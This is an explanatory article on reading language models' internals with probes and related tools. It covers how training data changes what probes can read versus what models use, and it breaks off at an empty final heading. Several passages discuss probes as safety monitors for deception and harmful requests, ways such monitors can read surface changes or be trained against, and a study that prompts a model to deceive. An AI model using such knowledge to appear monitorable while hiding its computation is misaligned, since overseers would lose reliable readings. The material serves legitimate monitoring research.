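# Reshaping training data so that a model's internals look readable: what changes and what gets hidden

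## How a model's internals are read

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and uses them to produce new text. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent. Researchers build tools, called *readers* here, that take a model's internal numbers and return a statement about them, for instance that a user is asking for something harmful. The simplest reader, the probe, was first used to diagnose finished models. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers have since adapted probes for use as safety monitors, which can flag dangerous requests or signs of deception with less computation than a second model that reads all the text.

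Training affects what can be read from a model's internals, so a developer who wants clearer readings can change the training data. Suppose a team adds several thousand varied requests, some harmful and some harmless, and trains its chatbot again. Its probe used to rank a harmful request above a harmless one 80 times in 100, and now does so 95 times in 100. The model may have learned to compute harmfulness more cleanly and base its refusals on the result, or it may refuse exactly as before, and training has only moved some by-product of the computation to a place where the probe detects it. The team cannot tell from the probe's score which of these happened.

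### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which each layer of the model then revises in turn. The vector at a given layer and token position is an *activation*. The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 14.7 million numbers.

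A layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output to the incoming vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws its next token from those scores.

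The residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated every vector in it, and rotated the matrices that interact with it to match, the model would behave just as it did before. But a reader built before the rotation would fail afterwards. So, at least in principle, the internals can look completely different to a reader without any change in the model's behaviour.

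### Concepts as directions

Most methods for reading a model's internals rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents a concept such as "this text is in French" as a direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the concept applies, the further the activation lies along that direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three claims that go by this name: that a simple classifier can detect the concept from the activations, that pushing activations along the direction changes the output, and that an activation is a sum of such directions. The first claim can be true of a concept that has no effect on the model's output.

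A *linear probe* tests whether a simple classifier can pick the concept out. Researchers gather examples with and without the concept, record the activation z at one layer for each, and fit a score of the form

q(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b.

Here v is a direction with as many entries as z, ⟨z, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. If z = (2, −1, 3), v = (1, 0, 1) and b = −4, the score q(z) is 2 + 0 + 3 − 4 = 1, so a probe with its threshold at zero classifies the concept as present. Only movement along v changes the score, so an activation can shift any distance at right angles to v without affecting it.

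One way to find v is logistic regression, which adjusts v and b until they separate the two groups of examples as well as possible. Another is the *difference of means*, which needs no fitting. It sets v to the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average of those without it, or v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The two methods often give different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Tegmark, explains why, and an example in two dimensions shows the reason. Suppose that truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature moves it by an amount f along (1, 1), with f averaging zero among both true and false statements. The difference of means then points along (1, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activation. But the score along that direction is ±1 + f, so a large f can put it on the wrong side of zero. Along (1, −1), the two contributions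 of f cancel and the score is exactly ±1. Logistic regression therefore tilts towards (1, −1), which is a better detector but lies 45° away from the direction of truth.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model not to depend on a concept, so they looked for the direction along which activations change with that concept. In their test with bird images, the difference of means worked better for this than the fitted probes they tried.

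### Scoring a reader

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also written AUC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. For example, if three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 10 to each doesn't change it.

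A probe's AUROC applies only to the test set it was measured on, and it can be much lower on another. Bajwa and Poesio fitted five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three of them reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind used for fitting. On role-play scenarios in which the model has a reason to lie, the best of the five scored 0.706.

A probe's AUROC can also stay high after a real change in the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four models and applied them to eight successors that developers had made by training those models further. These were *original probes*, fitted before the training change and applied unaltered; a *refitted probe* is fitted again on the changed model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average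 unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the original probes' AUROC rose or fell by at most 0.027. Geometry helps explain this, since a 30° turn on its own leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups along the old direction, which is usually enough to keep unsafe prompts scoring above safe ones.

The same experiment gives a reason to interpret good probe scores with caution. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes were partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful.

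### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to keep track of far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. This works because most concepts are absent from most inputs. The paper cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but much of the later work on reading models' internals takes superposition as its starting point.

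The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts, each either absent (0) or present (1), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means only the first concept is present, −1 means only the second is, and 0 means neither or both. A decoder that checks the sign of h is wrong only when both concepts are present. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. A linear probe does much worse because it can only rescale and shift h. Since h mixes the two concepts equally, the probe explains at most half the variance of either one, however rare they are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

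Overlap between directions also distorts readings of concepts that a probe can find. Suppose three directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another. When the first concept is active with strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions is −½, although neither of those concepts is present. In a real layer, a reading includes many small contributions of this sort. The direction itself may also be inaccurate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can absorb other factors that occur alongside the concept in those examples. The data determines which concepts occur together and how often.

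### Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and steering

A probe can look only for a concept that someone has named and labelled in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network that converts an activation z into a much longer list of numbers, a = σ(Uz + c), and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, ẑ = Da + d. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Training makes ẑ match z closely while keeping most entries of a at zero. Researchers then name each entry after inspecting the texts that make it nonzero. These names may be unreliable. Shi and colleagues collect cases in which one concept splits across several entries, and they cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

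The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate layer, as though the model had to pick its next token there. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' examples, applying the lens to the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The method needs no training, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it is systematically biased towards certain words and gives poor results on several models, including BLOOM.

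In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the residual stream while the model runs to see how the output changes. The model's weights stay the same, which *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats as the main difference from training. The direction that detects a concept best is not necessarily the one that steers best. For deception and for high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio got their best detection on unfamiliar data from logistic regression and their strongest steering from the difference of means. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, and they suspect that the layout of their examples was partly responsible. They measured steering by the model's yes-or-no verdict on a transcript. On unfamiliar data, the steered model's written replies mostly changed much less than these verdicts did.

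### What counts as data

Developers train a language model in stages, and "data" refers to something different in each.

| Stage | One item of data | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A stretch of text: web page, code, scientific paper | Makes each next token more probable |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt with a demonstration answer | Makes that answer more probable, token by token |
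| Preference optimization | A prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer | Makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | A task, often with an environment to act in and a checker | Makes the model's own successful attempts more probable |

Pretraining is by far the largest stage of training. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models were each trained on 22 trillion tokens. Developers used other models to write a good part of that text, and the project produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen particular skills, a step that many teams now call mid-training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same next-token loss but trains on pairs of prompts and responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it.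 Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on preferences. Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then ran reinforcement learning against its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple classification loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can replace both steps. The order of the later stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while the largest K2-Horizon model had reinforcement learning first and fine-tuning last.

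Reinforcement learning differs from other kinds of training because the model writes the text it learns from during training. A developer can edit the tasks, environments and prompts, but can only indirectly affect the model's attempts.

A *data-level intervention* changes which examples a model trains on, or their text, labels or context, without changing the loss or the architecture. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gives the example of a model trained on mathematics worked out in pirate-speak. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. A team that wants only the mathematics could change the data in three ways. It could drop the pirate solutions, rewrite them in ordinary English, or put an instruction to talk like a pirate in front of every training prompt and leave the instruction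 out when people use the model. The third technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Because the instruction already accounts for the style, the model is less likely to adopt it as a habit.

The team could instead change the loss. Fel and colleagues write the general form as L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ), where θ is the model's weights and R is the ordinary task loss. The term ω uses the model's internal activity to measure how far it breaks a rule about the unwanted concept, and λ sets how much ω counts. The team could also change the architecture, for example by forcing all information through a layer whose entries have fixed names, such as "pirate". Or they could change the activations by adding the pirate direction to the residual stream during training, so that the weights don't have to learn to produce it, and removing it afterwards.

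*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) treats filtering, inoculation prompting, steering and changes to the reward as versions of one operation, which keeps training from crediting the unwanted concept for the model's success. These methods still act at different points. In reinforcement learning, using a new set of tasks changes the data, whereas replacing the reward r with r − λs, where s scores the unwanted concept, changes the objective. Using a probe to decide which examples to drop changes only the data, but the probe then helps shape the model it will later be used to read, and researchers disagree about whether that amounts to training against the probe.

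## Readable, present and used: three different properties

After the retraining in the earlier example, the team's probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more often. A change in any of three properties of a concept could explain this, and each property can change without the others.

A concept is *present* in a model's activations if someone with unlimited data and computing power could guess it better with the activations than without them. It is *readable* by a particular reader, such as a probe, if that reader can recover it from examples that weren't used to fit the reader. One probe may be able to read a concept that another can't. The model *uses* the concept if changing only the concept would change the model's output.

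A concept must be present to be readable, because no reader can recover information that the activations lack. Similarly, *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, states that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states carry information about it. The example below includes an exception to this second rule. Apart from these two rules, any combination of the three properties is possible.

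### An example with four points

Suppose a concept c and an unrelated feature a each equal +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a layer stores them as the activation (a, a·c).

| Concept c | Feature a | Activation (a, a·c) | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The two points with c = +1 lie at opposite corners of a square, and so do the two with c = −1. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no probe direction. Logistic regression also fails. A linear probe's score is v₁a + v₂ac + b, which equals b ± (v₁ + v₂) when c = +1 and b ± (v₁ − v₂) when c = −1, so the average score is b in both classes. Because the logistic loss is convex, two different scores give a higher average loss than their midpoint. The loss is therefore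 lowest when v₁ and v₂ are zero. Every example then gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

*LEACE* proves in general that no linear predictor beats a constant one under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation. The result doesn't cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss, and a hand-placed line can classify three of the four points correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that equal averages guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 only for a fully fitted probe scored on the data used to fit it.

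A reader that multiplies the two coordinates recovers c exactly, since a · (a·c) = a²c = c. So c is fully present, and a quadratic reader can recover it but a linear one can't.

Whether the model uses c depends on the layers above. Their output doesn't depend on c if they return the first coordinate, but it equals c if they return the product of the two coordinates. An ordinary network layer can compute this product. If the activation is (x, y), then (|x + y| − |x − y|)/2 equals c at all four points, and four units that set negative values to zero are enough to calculate it. The layers above could also output the second coordinate, a·c. Flipping c then flips the output, so the model uses c, although the output is +1 half the time for either value of c. A layer that kept a·c and discarded a would carry no information about c, yet the model would still be using c. This exception to the rule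 for use requires two effects to cancel exactly, which is presumably rare in trained networks.

A linear probe that performs at chance on a whole dataset may still succeed on part of it. Among the points with a = +1, the second coordinate is c, so a linear probe fitted on those points alone predicts c perfectly. In a study of chest radiographs, He and colleagues took a vision model's activations and removed the linearly readable information about whether a patient had a chest tube. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

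### What a high probe score leaves open

A high score can also mislead, because a probe is itself a small model that learns from labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also built a *control task* that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

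Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well on random tags. Cases like the four-point example are therefore awkward to study, because the probes flexible enough to find such a code are also the most able to learn the task themselves. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

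Control tasks can overstate how much a probe learns on its own. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. If the activations identify the word, they already contain most of the information needed for the control task.

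Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when transplanted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

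Good selectivity still doesn't show that a model uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), some networks learned tasks that required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, and others learned tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a more direct example. A language model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates, and when it picked a wrong one, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the right value 73.9% of the time.

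### Testing use by intervention

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by changing how the model represents it internally and checking how the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this by removing information from BERT's activations. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common class. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. With its original activations, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

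| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to read from BERT's final layer, but removing that information did not hurt the model's word predictions. In these runs BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was masked, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model may make slight use of them there. The evidence of use is clearest for part of speech, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is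 much harder to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and most of the collapse in accuracy would have happened whichever directions it removed.

Later work found the deletion method itself imprecise. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal did more damage than the original method in two of three cases, but not more than either of two newer methods that equalize the class averages. All three methods share another problem. A model can use information even when a probe for it scores at chance, as the four-point example shows, although Elazar and colleagues wrote that it can't. *LEACE* makes the more careful claim that a model can't use a concept if a family of readers can't predict it, provided the readers are expressive enough relative to the model.

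Swapping avoids some of these problems because it replaces one natural value with another. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes accordingly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) tried this on a vision model they had trained to count objects. They copied an object's activation from an image with two objects into an image with only that object. In the middle layers this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although a linear probe recovered the count poorly from such activations. The count was easiest to read in the final layers, where the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the activation there had no effect. Patching copies everything in an activation, though, not just the count. With three or four objects it often failed to restore the full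 count, so the middle layers probably held only a rough version of it.

Smaller interventions can separate what a probe reads from what the model uses within a single activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features, then ranked the features by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Deleting shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features found only on the probe list and 1% for random features. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than deleting the shared ones did.

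The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, so a larger effect was expected. The gap was also narrower in five resampled runs, 10.5% against 5.9%. The small effect of the probe-only features is more informative, since they dominated the probe's reading. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, which is a useful check because a deletion can change answers simply by breaking the model.

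### Reliance and expression

A developer who wants to control a concept has to decide which property to control. Fel and colleagues distinguish *reliance*, or use, which is whether the output depends on the concept, from *expression*, which is how much of the concept appears in the activations or the output. In their example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on it. A chatbot, by contrast, has to rely on recognizing harmfulness in order to refuse harmful requests, but it should not express harmfulness in its answers.

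Suppose the screener's activation holds an applicant's experience and gender, and for one applicant it is (3, 1). Screener A computes 2 × experience and gives a score of 6. Screener B computes 2 × experience + 0.5 × gender and gives 6.5. A probe on the second coordinate reads gender perfectly in both. The difference appears only under intervention:

| Change to the gender coordinate | Screener A | Screener B |
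|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6.5 |
| Delete it (set it to 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Swap in another applicant's value, −1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Perturb it by adding 0.2 | 6 | 6.6 |

Fel and colleagues prove that for linear scores like these, all such measures agree on whether reliance is zero. They can differ for nonlinear scores. Each measure also requires a direction that isolates gender. If the direction also carries career breaks, a swap changes both, and in the four-point example the difference of means gives no direction to swap along. An intervention at one layer also misses any effect gender had earlier, such as on how the model evaluated a career break. Changing only the gender in the résumé itself avoids both problems.

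### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept "remains monitorable" after training depends on the probe used to read it. Fel and colleagues therefore define five levels of monitorability, each allowing more of the original probe to change than the last.

| Level | Reader | What failure shows | What failure does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unaltered | The old direction no longer separates examples with the concept from examples without it | That a new linear probe would fail too |
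| 2 | A linear probe refitted at the same layer | The two groups differ little on average at this layer | That the layer lacks the concept, which may survive in combinations of coordinates |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe fitted at the same layer | The concept is absent from the activations tested, or too complex for this probe and its training data | That other token positions lack it, or that the model can't use it |
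| 4 | A probe at a different layer | This kind of reader doesn't find the concept at the layers tested | That untested layers and positions lack it |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | That model can't detect the concept in what it sees | Anything about the trained model's internals |

Success at any of the first four levels shows that the concept is present, but not that the model uses it. Success at level 5 doesn't show use either, because the separate model may find harmful content in a prompt that the trained model ignored. Comparing levels is often more informative than any single result. A model computes its later layers from its earlier ones, so if a level 3 probe fails and a probe at a later layer succeeds, the earlier layer already contained the information, either in a form that the first probe missed or at another token position.

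### A test for surface change

If retraining changed readability but not use, it changed only how the model's internals look. To test for this, the team with the chatbot needs pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that are otherwise as similar as possible. It runs the model on these pairs before and after retraining, and records how well each reader separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones and how much the model's behaviour differs within each pair.

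Suppose that before retraining, the chatbot refuses 70% of the harmful versions and 10% of the harmless ones, a difference of 60 percentage points. Retraining then raises the probe's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95. If the difference in refusals is still 60 points, retraining made harmfulness easier to read without changing how much the chatbot uses it. If the difference grows to 80 points, retraining changed that too. The team needs many pairs to tell these outcomes apart. With 100 pairs, sampling error alone is about 11 points either way on each measurement. Reducing it to 2 points takes around 2,500 pairs.

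Readability can also fall while use stays the same. Fel and colleagues trained a small network while repeatedly removing any linear trace of a concept they could find. By the end, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the concept's variance. Just after a fresh removal, the network's accuracy was 80%, close to the best possible 80.6% and far above the 65.2% it could have reached without the concept. The network was using the concept about as much as before, through a nonlinear code. The opposite happened in their bird-image experiment when they froze the layers below the probe. Training removed the classifier's reliance on the background, but the original probe still read the background as well as before.

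The difference in refusals can stay the same after retraining even if the way the model arrives at them changes. The chatbot might have switched from reacting to alarming words to judging the user's intent, with the same total effect on these pairs. Testing it on harmless requests that sound alarming would distinguish the two, and patching individual layers before and after retraining could show where the computation changed.

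## How the mix of training examples changes what can be read

The chatbot team in the earlier example did not use its probe to choose the new requests, so any gain in the probe's score was a by-product of the data. Researchers have measured similar side effects in game-playing networks, image classifiers and language models. In some cases the new data changed what the network computed, which made it easier to read. In others, training left a trace in the activations that is easy to detect, even on text unrelated to the training.

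### More varied game levels

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin. The game generates its levels at random. From each image of the screen, the network picks an action and estimates its chance of finishing the level.

The researchers examined the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns. They reduced the layer's activity to a few features, then displayed where on the screen each feature was active and whether it raised or lowered the estimate. In a network trained on freshly generated levels, they found features for coins, enemies, saws and other objects.

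To see whether the random levels were responsible, they trained other networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two for each size. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network without seeing how many levels it had trained on. A feature counted as interpretable if it kept picking out the same objects and affected the estimate in a way that made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable (average) | Lowest and highest rating |
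|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The network trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorized how long each level takes, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Memorizing is much less effective with tens of thousands of levels, so the network has to recognize the objects that matter. The networks trained on more levels were probably easier to read because they computed something different from the network trained on 100.

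The ratings are rough. For the network trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other judged 9%. Hilton and colleagues also say that a rater could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of a graph, and that they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Going from 100 training levels to 1,000 raised success on new levels by 11 points without raising the ratings, so interpretability did not simply follow performance.

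From these results they proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network usually forms interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. When the data varies too little, a network can do well in training without learning features general enough for a person to recognize. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, but it draws them with a handful of visual patterns and follows a few fixed rules. In line with the hypothesis, the researchers found readable features only in the layer that represents objects. The layers below it seemed to have memorized combinations of colours, and those above it mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

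The "if" half of the hypothesis is weaker, because training doesn't favour features that don't help with the task. The researchers tried to improve *feature visualization*, a method that searches for the image that most strongly activates part of a network, by generating the game's graphics at random and adding noise to the images. The method still produced only featureless clouds of colour. They suspect that a few simple visual shortcuts were enough to play the game even with the altered graphics. In image classifiers, scaling up models and datasets has also not made individual units easier for people to interpret.

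Hilton and colleagues also tested whether the network used the features they had identified. When they edited its weights to blind it to saws, failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures barely changed, so the network was using the saw feature. But when they made the saws invisible in the game instead, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws, which their analysis had missed. The researchers call the diversity hypothesis "highly unproven", and its main support comes from a single simple game.

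### Images without fragile patterns

Rewriting training examples can prevent a network from learning to use particular patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) to explain why a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. They argued that classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the label but that tiny changes to the image can reverse.

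In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

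where inf stands for the lowest value that any allowed δ can produce. Suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.5. If the worst change always lowers this product by 0.2, the average is still 0.3, so the feature is robust. If the worst change lowers it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3, and the feature now points to the wrong class.

To build a dataset with only robust features, the researchers began with a classifier already trained to resist such attacks. For each training image x, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels to produce an image x_r that the classifier's last internal layer responded to almost as it did to x. They did this by minimizing ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where g gives the activations of that layer. They then gave x_r the label of x. The features the robust classifier uses still predict the label, but everything else in x_r comes from the random starting image and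 so does not.

A new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way did well on the original test images and resisted attacks. As a control, the researchers rewrote the images with a standard classifier instead of the robust one. A classifier trained on that version had good accuracy but almost no resistance. Both results held when the new classifier had a different architecture from the one used for rewriting, so training on the images wasn't simply copying the old classifier's weights.

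The new classifier could no longer benefit from patterns that predict the label in real photographs but that the robust classifier does not use. Its loss and architecture were unchanged, so the change in its behaviour came from the data. The separation was only approximate. The researchers assumed that matching the robust classifier's activations left every other pattern in the starting image unchanged, but they could not check this for patterns they could not measure.

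They also built the reverse dataset. They altered each image very slightly so that a standard classifier would assign it to another class, then labeled it as that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a classifier trained on these images did well on ordinary test images. Fragile patterns alone are therefore informative enough to train a working classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy and resistance to attack but did not test a reader, so their evidence about readability is indirect. It does support a warning that readers designed to give tidy explanations can be inaccurate, because they may leave out patterns that the classifier relies on but that mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making explanations both meaningful and faithful requires changing how the model is trained.

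*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile patterns are. It objects that the original evidence came only from classifiers trained on labelled images, and proposes that a feature is truly useful only if it gives good representations under different ways of learning. It reports results from networks trained on the constructed datasets in four ways, with a linear probe fitted to each, and concludes that the fragile patterns are not real features by this standard. If that is right, how much a network relies on them depends on its training objective as well as its data.

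### How often facts appear together

How often a fact appears in a language model's pretraining data affects whether a linear reader can recover it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as those between a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument.

Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a model turns its activation s for "Miles Davis" into a final activation from which it predicts "trumpet". All the layers in between amount to a function F, which is far from linear in general. But for some relations a single matrix W and a single vector b work for almost every subject:

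F(s) ≈ Ws + b.

The researchers estimated W by averaging the slope of F (its matrix of partial derivatives) over eight examples of the relation. This average describes every musician if the slope is nearly the same for all of them, but no single W can do so if the slopes differ widely.

They scored the result with a measure called *causality*, which is how often an edit made with W changes the model's answer to the intended one. For example, they edited the activation for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this score requires the model's own answer to change, so it tests whether the model uses the information as well as whether the information can be read.

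They then counted how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same stretch of training text. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they could do this at eight points during pretraining. Causality correlated at 0.82 with these joint counts, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count alone and 0.59 for the answer's. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subject–answer pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. It made little difference when in pretraining a relation reached the threshold. Relations that passed it within the first 41 billion tokens, about 2% of training, were very likely to be linear by that point.

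A model can know a fact without representing it linearly. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples in the prompt, but causality was only 44%, so the linear reader poorly captured information the model was using. How the model recalls such facts is still unknown. Causality can also exceed accuracy. At one point in training, the relation between foods and countries had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%.

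The dependence is strong enough to estimate how often answers appear in the training data from a finished model. The researchers trained a predictor on OLMo's linearity scores and used it to estimate how often answers appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used the model's confidence and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. For "Princess Diana", which appears 27,094 times, the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

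These results are correlations, since the researchers did not change how often any fact appeared. Common facts may also appear in more varied contexts, and the models were generally more accurate on them. Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust their data to reach the thresholds. To test this directly, researchers could add several thousand documents about stars and constellations to the training data and check whether causality rises while accuracy stays about the same. If so, the extra data would have made the relation easier to read without teaching the model much.

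### The trace that narrow training leaves

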